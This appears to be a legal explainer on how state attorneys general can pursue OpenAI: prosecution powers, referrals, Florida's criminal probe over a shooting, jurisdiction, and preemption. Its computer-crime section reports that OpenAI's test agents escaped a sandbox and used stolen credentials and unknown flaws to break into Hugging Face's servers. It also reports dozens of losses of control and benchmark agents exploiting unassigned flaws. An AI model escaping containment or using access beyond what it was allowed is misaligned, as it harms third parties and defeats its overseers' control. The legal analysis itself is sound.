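Most attorneys general can bring criminal charges against an AI company only in limited circumstances. An office that cannot prosecute can make a referral, passing its evidence to another authority that can sue or prosecute. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a mass shooting. No attorney general is publicly known to have opened one over the Hugging Face break-in.

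### Which attorneys general can prosecute

| State | When the attorney general can prosecute |
|---|---|
| Delaware | For any state crime |
| Alabama | In any criminal case the attorney general chooses to take over |
| California | When the attorney general believes that a county is not adequately enforcing state law |
| Florida | For listed crimes that involve at least two judicial circuits |
| Texas | Usually only with a local prosecutor's consent |
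| Connecticut | Almost never, because a separate agency prosecutes crimes |

Florida has 20 judicial circuits, each with its own elected prosecutor. In 1986 voters created the Office of Statewide Prosecution, part of the attorney general's office, to pursue crimes that cross circuit lines. The office may prosecute only crimes listed in its statute, including murder, fraud and computer crime. The crime must generally occur in at least two circuits as part of a related transaction, or be part of an organized conspiracy that affects at least two circuits. In 2022, judges in Miami dismissed two voter-fraud cases because each alleged crime had happened in a single circuit. The state appealed, and in 2023 the legislature gave the office more power, but only over election crimes.

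Texas's attorney general depends much more on local prosecutors. After a district attorney declined to prosecute a sheriff over campaign contributions, Attorney General Ken Paxton's office obtained an indictment in a neighboring county, using a statute that let it prosecute election crimes. In *State v. Stephens* (2021), Texas's highest criminal court struck down that power, holding that the state constitution leaves prosecution to county and district attorneys unless they ask for help. The ruling may not last, because three of the judges who joined it lost their seats in 2024 after Paxton campaigned against them.

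Paxton could therefore sue OpenAI over ChatGPT on his own authority, but he would need a local prosecutor's invitation to charge the company with a computer crime. This requirement stops one politician from controlling every prosecution in the state, but it also leaves charging decisions to local offices that rarely have the staff for a case about AI agents.

### How referrals work

An attorney general usually refers a case by sending a letter that summarizes the facts and the laws the company may have broken, along with documents and the names of witnesses. California's investigative statute lets the attorney general share subpoenaed evidence with prosecutors in other states and the federal government if they agree to keep it confidential.

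Where an attorney general should send a referral depends on the suspected violation. A district attorney can charge a state crime. The FBI can investigate a federal crime, but a US attorney or another Justice Department prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. For a civil violation, the attorney general might send evidence of deceptive advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or to another state with a stronger law.

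None of these authorities has to act. A prosecutor may think the evidence is too weak or the case too expensive, and courts almost never order one to file charges. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. Even a referral between federal agencies may not result in a lawsuit. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, which still hadn't filed a lawsuit months later.

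The August 2026 letter makes no referral. The summary by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) lists only demands addressed to OpenAI. The signatories had no need to tell the police about the attack because Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement agencies. Hugging Face's public statement doesn't name the agencies, but *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI received an alert well before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. That alert almost certainly came from Hugging Face.

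A state referral could still be useful if it contained evidence the FBI lacked. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that there had been more than 80 losses of control. Hugging Face would know about only one of them.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

In early April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation into OpenAI that covered national security, child protection and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. The gunman killed two people and wounded six. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reported that the inquiry became criminal on 21 April, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner.

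The Office of Statewide Prosecution subpoenaed OpenAI for the following records, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026):

- policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others;
- policies and training materials from the same period on cooperating with law enforcement and reporting crimes;
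- organizational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting;
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

The staff lists could help prosecutors work out who was responsible for a policy. The prosecutors did not ask for Ikner's conversations, which they already had. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

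Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have aided the crime. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carried it out.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity. She said the company had volunteered information to law enforcement and was still cooperating.

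Uthmeier's theory faces a serious problem, because a person who aids a crime in Florida must intend it to happen, and the state would have to prove that someone at OpenAI did. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two federal prosecutions that show how difficult this could be. Executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, were guilty of promoting prostitution after its staff edited illegal advertisements and coached advertisers on how to get around its rules. FedEx, which had given illegal online pharmacies the same service as its other customers, faced charges for shipping their drugs despite repeated government warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case during the trial.

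On the known facts, OpenAI's position is closer to FedEx's. A prospective student could ask when the campus is busiest and get the same answer as Ikner. Uthmeier also says OpenAI should have alerted the police to the conversation. That may be a fair criticism of its policies, but failing to report a threat is very different from wanting the attack to succeed.

The subpoenaed policies would more likely support a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life rather than an intention to kill. Prosecutors would also have to show that OpenAI's recklessness caused the deaths even though Ikner chose to shoot.

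OpenAI could also challenge the office's jurisdiction, because the shooting took place in only one circuit. Uthmeier has since added to the investigation the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose suspected killer also used ChatGPT. The students died in another part of the state, but two attacks by unconnected suspects are not obviously a "related transaction". The elected prosecutor in Tallahassee could bring a case over the shooting there without this jurisdictional problem.

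In September, Perry reported that Uthmeier was looking into how much OpenAI's executives knew and how closely they were involved. On 29 September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the inquiry as one into possible charges. No charges against OpenAI or its executives were publicly known as of early December 2026.

### Computer-crime law and the Hugging Face break-in

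California's attorney general could try to prosecute the break-in under section 502 of the state's Penal Code, but only federal prosecutors can bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction under either law.

| Offense | Prohibited conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| California Penal Code, section 502(c)(7) | Accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access | Knowledge |
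| CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information | Intent to access |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause unauthorized damage | Knowledge of the sending and intent to cause damage |
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage | Intent to access, and recklessness about the damage |

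The agents' actions match most of this conduct. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers and take information. A person who did the same would probably have violated the CFAA, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

The agents accessed the servers, but a court cannot convict software. Criminal law has long held a person responsible for a crime committed through an innocent helper, such as a child. California's statute makes a similar argument against OpenAI easier because it covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and OpenAI started the test that led to the break-in. But prosecutors would also have to prove that OpenAI knew what it was causing.

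Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that the models sought access on purpose, and cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that defines legal intent by how a system functions. Even if a judge accepted this argument, the prosecutor would still have to persuade the judge to attribute that intent to OpenAI. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

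According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI says it did not instruct the agents to act this way or foresee that they would. It did intend them to hack the practice targets in its benchmark. Above the Law considers the sandbox good evidence that OpenAI did not intend them to hack anyone else.

A prosecutor could respond with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could affect this analysis. OpenAI had disabled its filters, and it resumed the tests two days after agents took over an internal service. There was also a published warning in May. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that in the original ExploitGym study, which had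 a coauthor from OpenAI, GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets but captured 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one.

That study shows that agents may ignore the assigned route, but it does not show that OpenAI believed the agents were inside another company's servers. A prosecutor's best evidence would be a message from an engineer who suspected this and decided not to check. If staff knew about the access and left the agents running, the state could argue that OpenAI knowingly caused it from then on. OpenAI says it detected the activity only on 19 July, after the attack was over.

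Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that OpenAI could be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) for recklessly testing a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But recklessness in that section applies only to the damage. The access itself must be intentional, and careless containment doesn't meet that requirement.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that offer less support than they first appear to, because both defendants deliberately sent software into other people's systems, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student who designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread across the country and did more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker allegedly damaged a car's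 systems with a remote software update.

Courts have not settled how the CFAA applies to AI agents, even when the agents follow instructions. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agents shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, and at first won an injunction. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Perplexity's agents had the account holders' permission, but OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face.

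In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Justice Department to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. As Alston & Bird note, the order doesn't expand the statute, so it can't make up for a lack of the intent the statute requires.

The CFAA also allows civil suits by anyone who suffers enough loss, including a government whose own computers the agents entered. A state would still have to prove the same intent, and the act bars civil suits over negligently designed software. Hugging Face could sue too, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to.

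### Arguments for and against corporate liability

A company usually commits a crime through its employees. Under federal law, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule the Supreme Court approved in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). Some states require that a senior manager was involved. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a person, so the federal rule doesn't automatically make a company responsible for what the agent does.

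The case for extending responsibility rests on control. OpenAI chose the model, the task and the safeguards, and it would have benefited from the results. If no employee intended the break-in and the law can't punish the model, nobody can be held criminally responsible, even for a serious hack. A company might then prefer to know less about its agents. In civil cases, California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the system's autonomy, although the defendant can still dispute causation. The law doesn't apply to prosecutions.

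Criminal law also punishes some people who ignore a known danger, even if they didn't want anyone to get hurt. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a woman's dogs killed a neighbor after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened or attacked people and other animals. The California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering a life. If enough of OpenAI's 80 losses of control threatened people's safety, a prosecutor could compare them with the dogs' earlier incidents.

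The main argument against criminal liability is that a conviction declares the defendant blameworthy, but OpenAI was trying to contain its agents while it measured a danger. If one escape could lead to charges, a lab might run fewer hacking tests or keep quiet about what went wrong. Civil penalties can make a careless company pay without requiring a judge to stretch the meaning of intent.

Past prosecutions also suggest that juries and prosecutors hesitate to blame companies for accidents with new products. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, although the state argued that the company knew the car's fuel tank was dangerous. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

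The objection based on intent is strong for a break-in that injured nobody, because the hacking statutes require knowing or intentional access. It would be much weaker if an escaped agent shut down a hospital and patients died, because California's manslaughter law covers criminal negligence and applies to companies. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Its fine was about $3.5 million, which shows that a criminal penalty may cost a large company little when no executive faces prison.

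Legislators could fill the gap by making it a crime to test or release a dangerous system recklessly. Uthmeier's proposed Florida bill is broader. It would cover companies with "practical control" over an AI product's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* (2026) describes a company as liable whenever its system "is involved in a crime". Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor.

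Uthmeier announced the bill in September, before anyone had drafted it. He plans to seek its passage in the session that begins in March, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*. Unless the bill requires proof of recklessness, it could punish a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not apply to the 2025 shooting.

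### Parallel civil and criminal cases

Florida is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman while state prosecutors conduct a criminal investigation of the company. A criminal investigation affects a civil case even if it never leads to charges.

The prospect of criminal charges affects testimony most, because the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Altman or an engineer could refuse on that basis in a civil deposition. A company has no such right, so OpenAI must still produce its records, even if the employee who holds them fears prosecution. The state might therefore get an engineer's messages without being able to make the engineer explain them.

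When a person refuses to answer a question, a civil jury in federal court and many states may infer that the answer would have hurt that person. California's Evidence Code forbids that inference.

A defendant can also ask the judge for a stay, which pauses all or part of the civil case until the criminal one ends. Judges consider how much the two cases overlap and how far a delay would harm the plaintiff and the public. They are more likely to grant a stay after prosecutors file charges, when the defendant's risk is clearer. A long stay would conflict with Uthmeier's request for an urgent injunction against OpenAI. The judge could instead postpone only the testimony of people who might face charges.

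Civil lawyers and prosecutors can often share evidence, but the government must act in good faith. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case, but suggested the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect criminal evidence. Florida's rules for lawyers also forbid threatening criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil case, so Uthmeier's office could not offer to drop its criminal investigation just to get a better settlement.

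Prosecutors are less free to share evidence with civil lawyers. Grand jury secrecy often prevents them from disclosing what they have learned unless a judge approves. A civil team that expects to need OpenAI's logs should therefore request them itself.

A company facing possible charges has good reason to volunteer less information. Its lawyers may advise against publishing anything like OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, because prosecutors could quote it at trial. Engineers may also stop talking to investigators. Prosecutors can sometimes get the engineers' testimony by granting immunity, which stops the state from using what they say against them. An attorney general without criminal jurisdiction usually has to ask a prosecutor to grant it.

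## How far a state's power reaches beyond its borders

Most states that have acted against OpenAI are trying to control a company based in San Francisco. To succeed, a state needs a court with power over the company, a law that covers what the company did, and a way to enforce the result in California. It may have one of these without the others. For example, Florida's courts can almost certainly hear a claim that ChatGPT harmed a child in Tampa, but that doesn't mean Florida can stop OpenAI from training a model in California.

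### Can the state's courts hear the case?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that particular defendant, before it can order a company to do anything. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits this power, whether an attorney general or a private plaintiff sues.

A state's courts have general jurisdiction over a company that is "at home" in the state, which usually means it is incorporated or headquartered there. Those courts can hear any claim against the company, wherever the events happened. OpenAI is at home in both California and Delaware.

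Other states usually need specific jurisdiction. The company must have deliberately done business in the state or directed its conduct there, and the claim must "arise out of or relate to" those contacts.

In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted "relate to" broadly. A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, so it argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the crash. The Court held that Montana's courts could hear the case because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model there and the crash had killed a Montana resident.

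OpenAI would have a weaker argument than Ford did, because OpenAI itself delivers each ChatGPT answer to the user's phone, while previous owners had brought Ford's cars into the state. But the Court said in *Ford* that it was not deciding how the rules apply to internet transactions.

In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), Brandon Briskin, who had bought clothes on his phone in California, alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed his payment, secretly collected his data. Shopify replied that it had not singled out California because it treated customers everywhere alike. A federal appeals court in California held that a company can aim its conduct at a state without favoring that state over others, and that Shopify had done so by knowingly taking data from a device in California. The sole dissenter, Judge Consuelo Callahan, objected that jurisdiction would now depend on where customers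 took their phones.

*Briskin* helps a state that sues a developer with many users there. It binds federal courts in nine western states, including Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Those states sued OpenAI in their own courts, which may find the decision persuasive but don't have to follow it.

Florida has a good case for jurisdiction over OpenAI even without *Briskin*. Its attorney general's office alleges that ChatGPT has thousands of users in Highlands County alone and that OpenAI earns millions of dollars a year from offering its products to Floridians. Courts assess each company's contacts with the state separately. Florida's case is strongest against OpenAI OpCo, which manages the subscriptions, and weaker against OpenAI Holdings, which it sued mainly for owning the technology. Losing Holdings as a defendant would matter little if the companies that run ChatGPT remained in the case.

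### A chief executive sued personally

Florida can't rely only on OpenAI's contacts with the state to sue Sam Altman, a California resident, in its courts. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let an actress sue a Florida newspaper editor in California over an article about her life there, because he had aimed the article at California. The Court said judges must assess each defendant's own contacts with the state, though working for a company doesn't protect an employee from being sued there.

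Florida law gives executives more protection. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman attacked at a Florida convenience store sued the head of the company that owned the chain, alleging poor security. The Florida Supreme Court dismissed the case against him because he had acted outside Florida and only on the company's behalf. This protection does not cover fraud or other intentional misconduct.

The state alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the conduct that affected Florida. Under *Doe*, its best claims against him are that he knowingly made false statements. A claim that he carelessly approved a ChatGPT feature in San Francisco looks much more like the failed claim about store security.

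Two cofounders of an AI company made a similar objection in an Orlando federal court, arguing that they had no connection to Florida, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). If Altman won on this ground, Florida could still sue the OpenAI companies, and California could still sue him.

### A test that touched nobody in the state

Having many users in a state doesn't give that state jurisdiction over everything a company does. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), people from other states joined Californians in suing a drugmaker in California. The company sold large quantities of the drug there, but the Supreme Court ruled that California courts couldn't hear the nonresidents' claims because they had not bought the drug, taken it or been injured in the state. If Iowa sued OpenAI over a hacking test in San Francisco,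 the company could likewise argue that Iowans' use of ChatGPT is unrelated to the test.

Iowa can reply that its claim is about what OpenAI told or failed to tell Iowans about its testing. That argument would probably be enough for jurisdiction, but Iowa could not then win just by proving that the testing was careless.

The issue is harder if an escaped agent enters a computer in the state. In *Ohio v. Wyandotte Chemicals* (1971), Ohio sued companies in Michigan and Canada for allegedly putting mercury into waters that flowed to Lake Erie. The Supreme Court declined to hear the suit, partly because Ohio's own courts could. But a lab may not know which computers an agent will attack, unlike a factory owner who knows where a river flows. OpenAI could argue that the victim's location was a matter of chance. New York, where Hugging Face is based, has a closer connection to the July attack than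 Iowa or Florida does, but it would still have to answer this argument.

Pennsylvania, whose attorney general signed the August 2026 letter, may have a way around the problem. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business in the state agree to face any claim in its courts. If OpenAI has registered there, Pennsylvania's courts could probably hear a case about a test in San Francisco, though the state would still need a law that covered the test. Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote decided *Mallory*, suggested that such registration laws may violate the Commerce Clause, so OpenAI could make that argument.

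OpenAI is not publicly known to have asked a court to dismiss any state's suit for lack of personal jurisdiction.

### OpenAI's removal of Florida's case

OpenAI tried to move Florida's lawsuit to federal court on 2 July 2026 through a procedure called removal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. It argued that one of the ten counts, which alleges a violation of the federal children's privacy rule, raised a question of federal law and allowed the whole case to move to federal court. It also said that applying the federal law to AI research services was a novel question.

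Eight days later, Florida asked the federal judge, Aileen Cannon, to return the case to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay.

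Precedent favored Florida. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drugmaker under state law and used a violation of federal labeling rules as evidence of negligence. The Supreme Court held that the case belonged in state court. The Court allowed an exception in *Grable v. Darue* (2005) for a property dispute that depended entirely on the meaning of a federal tax law. Florida's case does not depend entirely on the privacy law, since most of its counts do not involve that law.

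Cannon sent the case back to state court in September. Mealey's reports that she also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which a federal law so dominates a subject that judges treat a state claim as federal. OpenAI's removal of the case to federal court delayed it by about ten weeks. Federal law generally bars appeals of this kind of decision to send a case back.

A technology company can face large liabilities in state court. New Mexico kept its case against Meta out of federal court, Tom's Hardware notes, and in August 2026 won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty. Federal judges apply the same state law to a state's claims, but OpenAI might expect them to be more cautious about extending it to AI.

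Another ground for removal could suit an AI developer better. Federal law lets a company remove a case to federal court if it concerns acts the company performed under a federal officer's direction. A judge accepted this argument from Snap in a dispute with Florida because the company had run public information campaigns for the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*. *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court* (Minsky, 2025) reported that Florida then asked an appeals court to return the case to state court. A lab that ran a hacking test at a federal agency's direction could make a similar argument if sued over that test, but the argument would hardly help it against a claim about what ChatGPT told a teenager.

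### Can the state's law govern conduct elsewhere?

A court with jurisdiction over OpenAI must still decide whether the state's law covers what the company did. Courts in many states presume that a statute applies only inside the state unless the legislature indicated otherwise.

Courts then have to decide where the conduct happened. In *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), New York's highest court held that the state's consumer-protection law applies if the company deceives the consumer in New York, even if it devised the scheme elsewhere. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI wrote a deceptive advertisement in San Francisco and showed it to a parent in Des Moines, the deception would occur in Iowa.

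California has a stronger claim over an unsafe test because the careless decisions happen at the lab. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to unpaid overtime that employees had worked in other states, although Oracle had decided in California not to pay it. OpenAI could cite *Sullivan* if its test ran in an out-of-state data center. California's attorney general could answer that the unlawful act was the careless design and supervision of the test, which took place in San Francisco.

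The Constitution also limits state laws that a legislature clearly intended to apply outside the state. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read it as preventing states from interfering too much with that trade.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened this limit. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The Court upheld the ban, even though almost all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere and farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost of changing how they raised pigs. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business in other states.

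The Court in *Ross* did not give states power over business with no connection to them. It distinguished California's ban from laws that directly regulate transactions entirely outside the state. In 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, Arkansas and Nebraska upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law on generic drug prices, because the law controlled sales between drugmakers and wholesalers outside Minnesota.

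Florida could therefore probably ban the sale of an AI model within the state until an independent expert had tested it. OpenAI might respond by changing how it trains every model, but *Ross* allows that kind of indirect effect. OpenAI could instead block users in Florida and continue operating elsewhere. It could still argue that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded the benefit to Floridians. That argument failed in *Ross*, though the justices disagreed about why.

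An order to stop training a model in California is much harder to defend. It would apply even if OpenAI never offered the model to anyone in Florida, and it would delay the model for users in every other state. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker in order to change its sales practices in states where they were lawful. *BMW* was about punitive damages, but OpenAI could make the same objection to an injunction.

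The Florida Attorney General's Office seems to have recognized the limit in June, when it asked the court to stop the company's practices "in the State of Florida". The September motion that Stan describes goes further, seeking to halt the development of new models. Texas worded its request more carefully, asking a judge to block unapproved models within Texas.

A judge in Highlands County could avoid reaching beyond Florida's borders by limiting any order to what OpenAI offers Floridians. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to act outside the state, so the location of OpenAI's computers would not by itself rule out a broader order. But Florida would have to show why an order limited to sales in Florida would not protect its residents.

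### Can the state enforce its demands elsewhere?

Alabama's attorney general could mail a subpoena to San Francisco, but his investigators can't go there and force OpenAI to comply. His office wrote in its subpoena that OpenAI OpCo is "ordered to appear" before him. If the office asked an Alabama judge to enforce the subpoena, OpenAI could dispute the judge's jurisdiction over it.

Exxon lost a similar dispute in Massachusetts. The state's attorney general demanded the Texas company's internal records on climate change to find out whether it had misled consumers. In *Exxon Mobil v. Attorney General* (2018), the state's highest court upheld jurisdiction because Exxon marketed fuel through more than 300 branded stations in Massachusetts and the investigation was partly about that marketing. Alabama could likewise argue that records of a San Francisco test would show whether OpenAI had misled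 Alabamians about safety. OpenAI could more easily resist a request unrelated to its business in Alabama.

Alabama might also seek help from California's courts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Interstate Depositions and Discovery Act, which lets a party "domesticate" a subpoena from another state. The process is simple:

1. The party sends the subpoena to a court clerk in the county where the witness or documents are.
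2. The clerk issues a local subpoena with the same terms.
3. The party serves it on the witness.
4. A local judge settles any objections under local law.

The act applies only to subpoenas issued under a court's authority, so an attorney general's own investigative subpoena probably doesn't qualify. Alabama would first need an order from an Alabama judge, and might then have to start a separate case in California to enforce it.

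The ten states that have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT can use ordinary discovery instead. They would need California's help mainly to question people outside the case, such as former OpenAI engineers or staff at METR.

A state that wins money at trial can usually collect it in other states. The Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause requires states to honor each other's final judgments, and California has a quick procedure for registering other states' money judgments. If an Iowa court ordered OpenAI to repay Iowa consumers, OpenAI could not block enforcement in California by arguing that a California court would have decided the case differently.

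A state is less certain to collect civil penalties through another state's courts. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), states don't have to enforce each other's penal judgments, which punish a wrong against the public. Nevada's supreme court relied on this rule in 2011 when it refused to enforce a California judgment penalizing a company for an illegal billboard. A California judge might treat Iowa's penalties against OpenAI the same way. Iowa could still try to collect from OpenAI's property in Iowa, including money that customers there owe it.

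California's quick procedure doesn't cover injunctions. Its courts also don't have to enforce a temporary injunction from Florida, because the Full Faith and Credit Clause generally applies only to final judgments. If OpenAI disobeyed, the Florida judge could hold it in contempt and fine it. The company would probably obey while it appealed, since it wants to keep doing business in Florida and has reason not to anger the judge who will hear the rest of the case.

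OpenAI could also ignore a lawsuit, let the state win by default, and later argue in California that the other state's court had no jurisdiction. This is risky, because if it lost that argument it would have no chance to dispute the facts. If it instead contests jurisdiction in the first court and loses, it can't raise the issue again in California.

### Iowa, Florida and California compared

The table applies these rules to a lab headquartered in San Francisco with users in every state. In this example, the internal test took place in San Francisco and affected nobody in Iowa or Florida.

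| State | Subject of the case | Can its courts hear it? | Can its law apply? | Can it enforce the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Deceptive advertisement | Yes, if the lab directed it at Iowans | Yes | Repayment to consumers, yes; California might refuse to collect civil penalties |
| Iowa | Harmed resident | Yes, because the lab serves users in Iowa | Yes | Money for the resident, yes |
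| Iowa | Unsafe internal test | Probably not, unless the claim is about what the lab told Iowans | Probably not, because Iowa's consumer law requires a link to sales or advertising | California could reject the judgment if Iowa's court lacked jurisdiction and the lab had not contested it there |
| Florida | Deceptive advertisement | Yes; a chief executive might have to be tied to the statement personally | Yes | An order to stop the advertisement in Florida, yes, through contempt |
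| Florida | Harmed resident | Yes, because the lab serves users in Florida | Yes, and Florida could probably restrict the product within the state | Money for the resident, yes |
| Florida | Unsafe internal test | Probably not, unless the claim is about what the lab told Floridians | Florida could restrict sales of the model in the state, but probably could not stop its training | California would not have to enforce a temporary injunction |
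| California | Deceptive advertisement | Yes | Yes, possibly even for people in other states | Yes, directly |
| California | Harmed resident | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly |
| California | Unsafe internal test | Yes | Yes, if the state can prove an unlawful practice or a public nuisance | Yes, including by an order to change the test |

### Should one state set AI policy for the country?

Florida's request to halt model development shows why many people object to leaving AI policy to individual states. If the judge granted it in full, a court in a county of about 100,000 people would decide when the whole country could use OpenAI's next model. People in other states can't vote out Florida's attorney general. Several states could also give a lab conflicting orders about the same model. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws (Rinkerman, 2026).

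The state attorneys general's August 2026 *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* bases its demand on a possible danger to "the citizens of our States". This is a fair point, since Iowans cannot vote in California and Congress has not passed a general law on AI development. Carmakers already answer to juries in every state where their cars injure people. There is no obvious reason to treat a company that earns money from Iowans differently because its product is software.

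Leaving oversight of internal tests to the lab's home state would still allow one state to set national policy, because most of the largest American developers are based in California. If California's attorney general decided not to act, people everywhere would be exposed to the risk.

How far a state's power should reach depends on what it asks the court to do. A state should be free to punish lies told to its residents, obtain compensation for those who are hurt, and set conditions on products sold to its residents. An order to halt training is different because it takes that decision away from every other state.

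A state may be able to act against an outside danger before it causes a disaster. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to stop smelters across the border from emitting fumes that were killing its forests and crops. But Georgia had proof that the fumes were reaching it, and Iowa would need comparable evidence that escaped AI agents were likely to reach computers in the state.

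If Iowa had that evidence, it could ask the court to apply California's nuisance law. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), people in Vermont sued a New York paper mill for polluting a lake between the two states, and the Supreme Court held that they could use only New York's nuisance law. The Court reasoned that a mill that had to follow every affected state's rules would face conflicting standards. That result depended on the federal Clean Water Act, so no court has to apply it to AI. It would still be a sensible compromise, since harmed states could sue while the lab followed one set of rules for its tests.

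## Federal limits: preemption, Section 230 and the First Amendment

Federal law can defeat a state's case against an AI developer even if the state has good evidence and jurisdiction. The developer may argue that a federal law preempts, or displaces, the state's law. It may also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech or Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Section 230 and the First Amendment could probably defeat only some of the states' claims against OpenAI.

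### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Preemption can happen in several ways:

- Congress expressly lists the state laws it is overriding.
- Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, as it has done with nuclear safety.
- A company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

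Federal approval of a product doesn't necessarily protect its maker from state law. The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician, lost her arm after an injection of a nausea drug and sued under Vermont law over the drug's warnings. The manufacturer argued that federal approval of the label shielded it from her claim. The US Supreme Court upheld her award, partly because Congress had known about such lawsuits for decades and had not barred them. An AI developer would have a weaker defense because no federal agency approves its models under a general AI statute.

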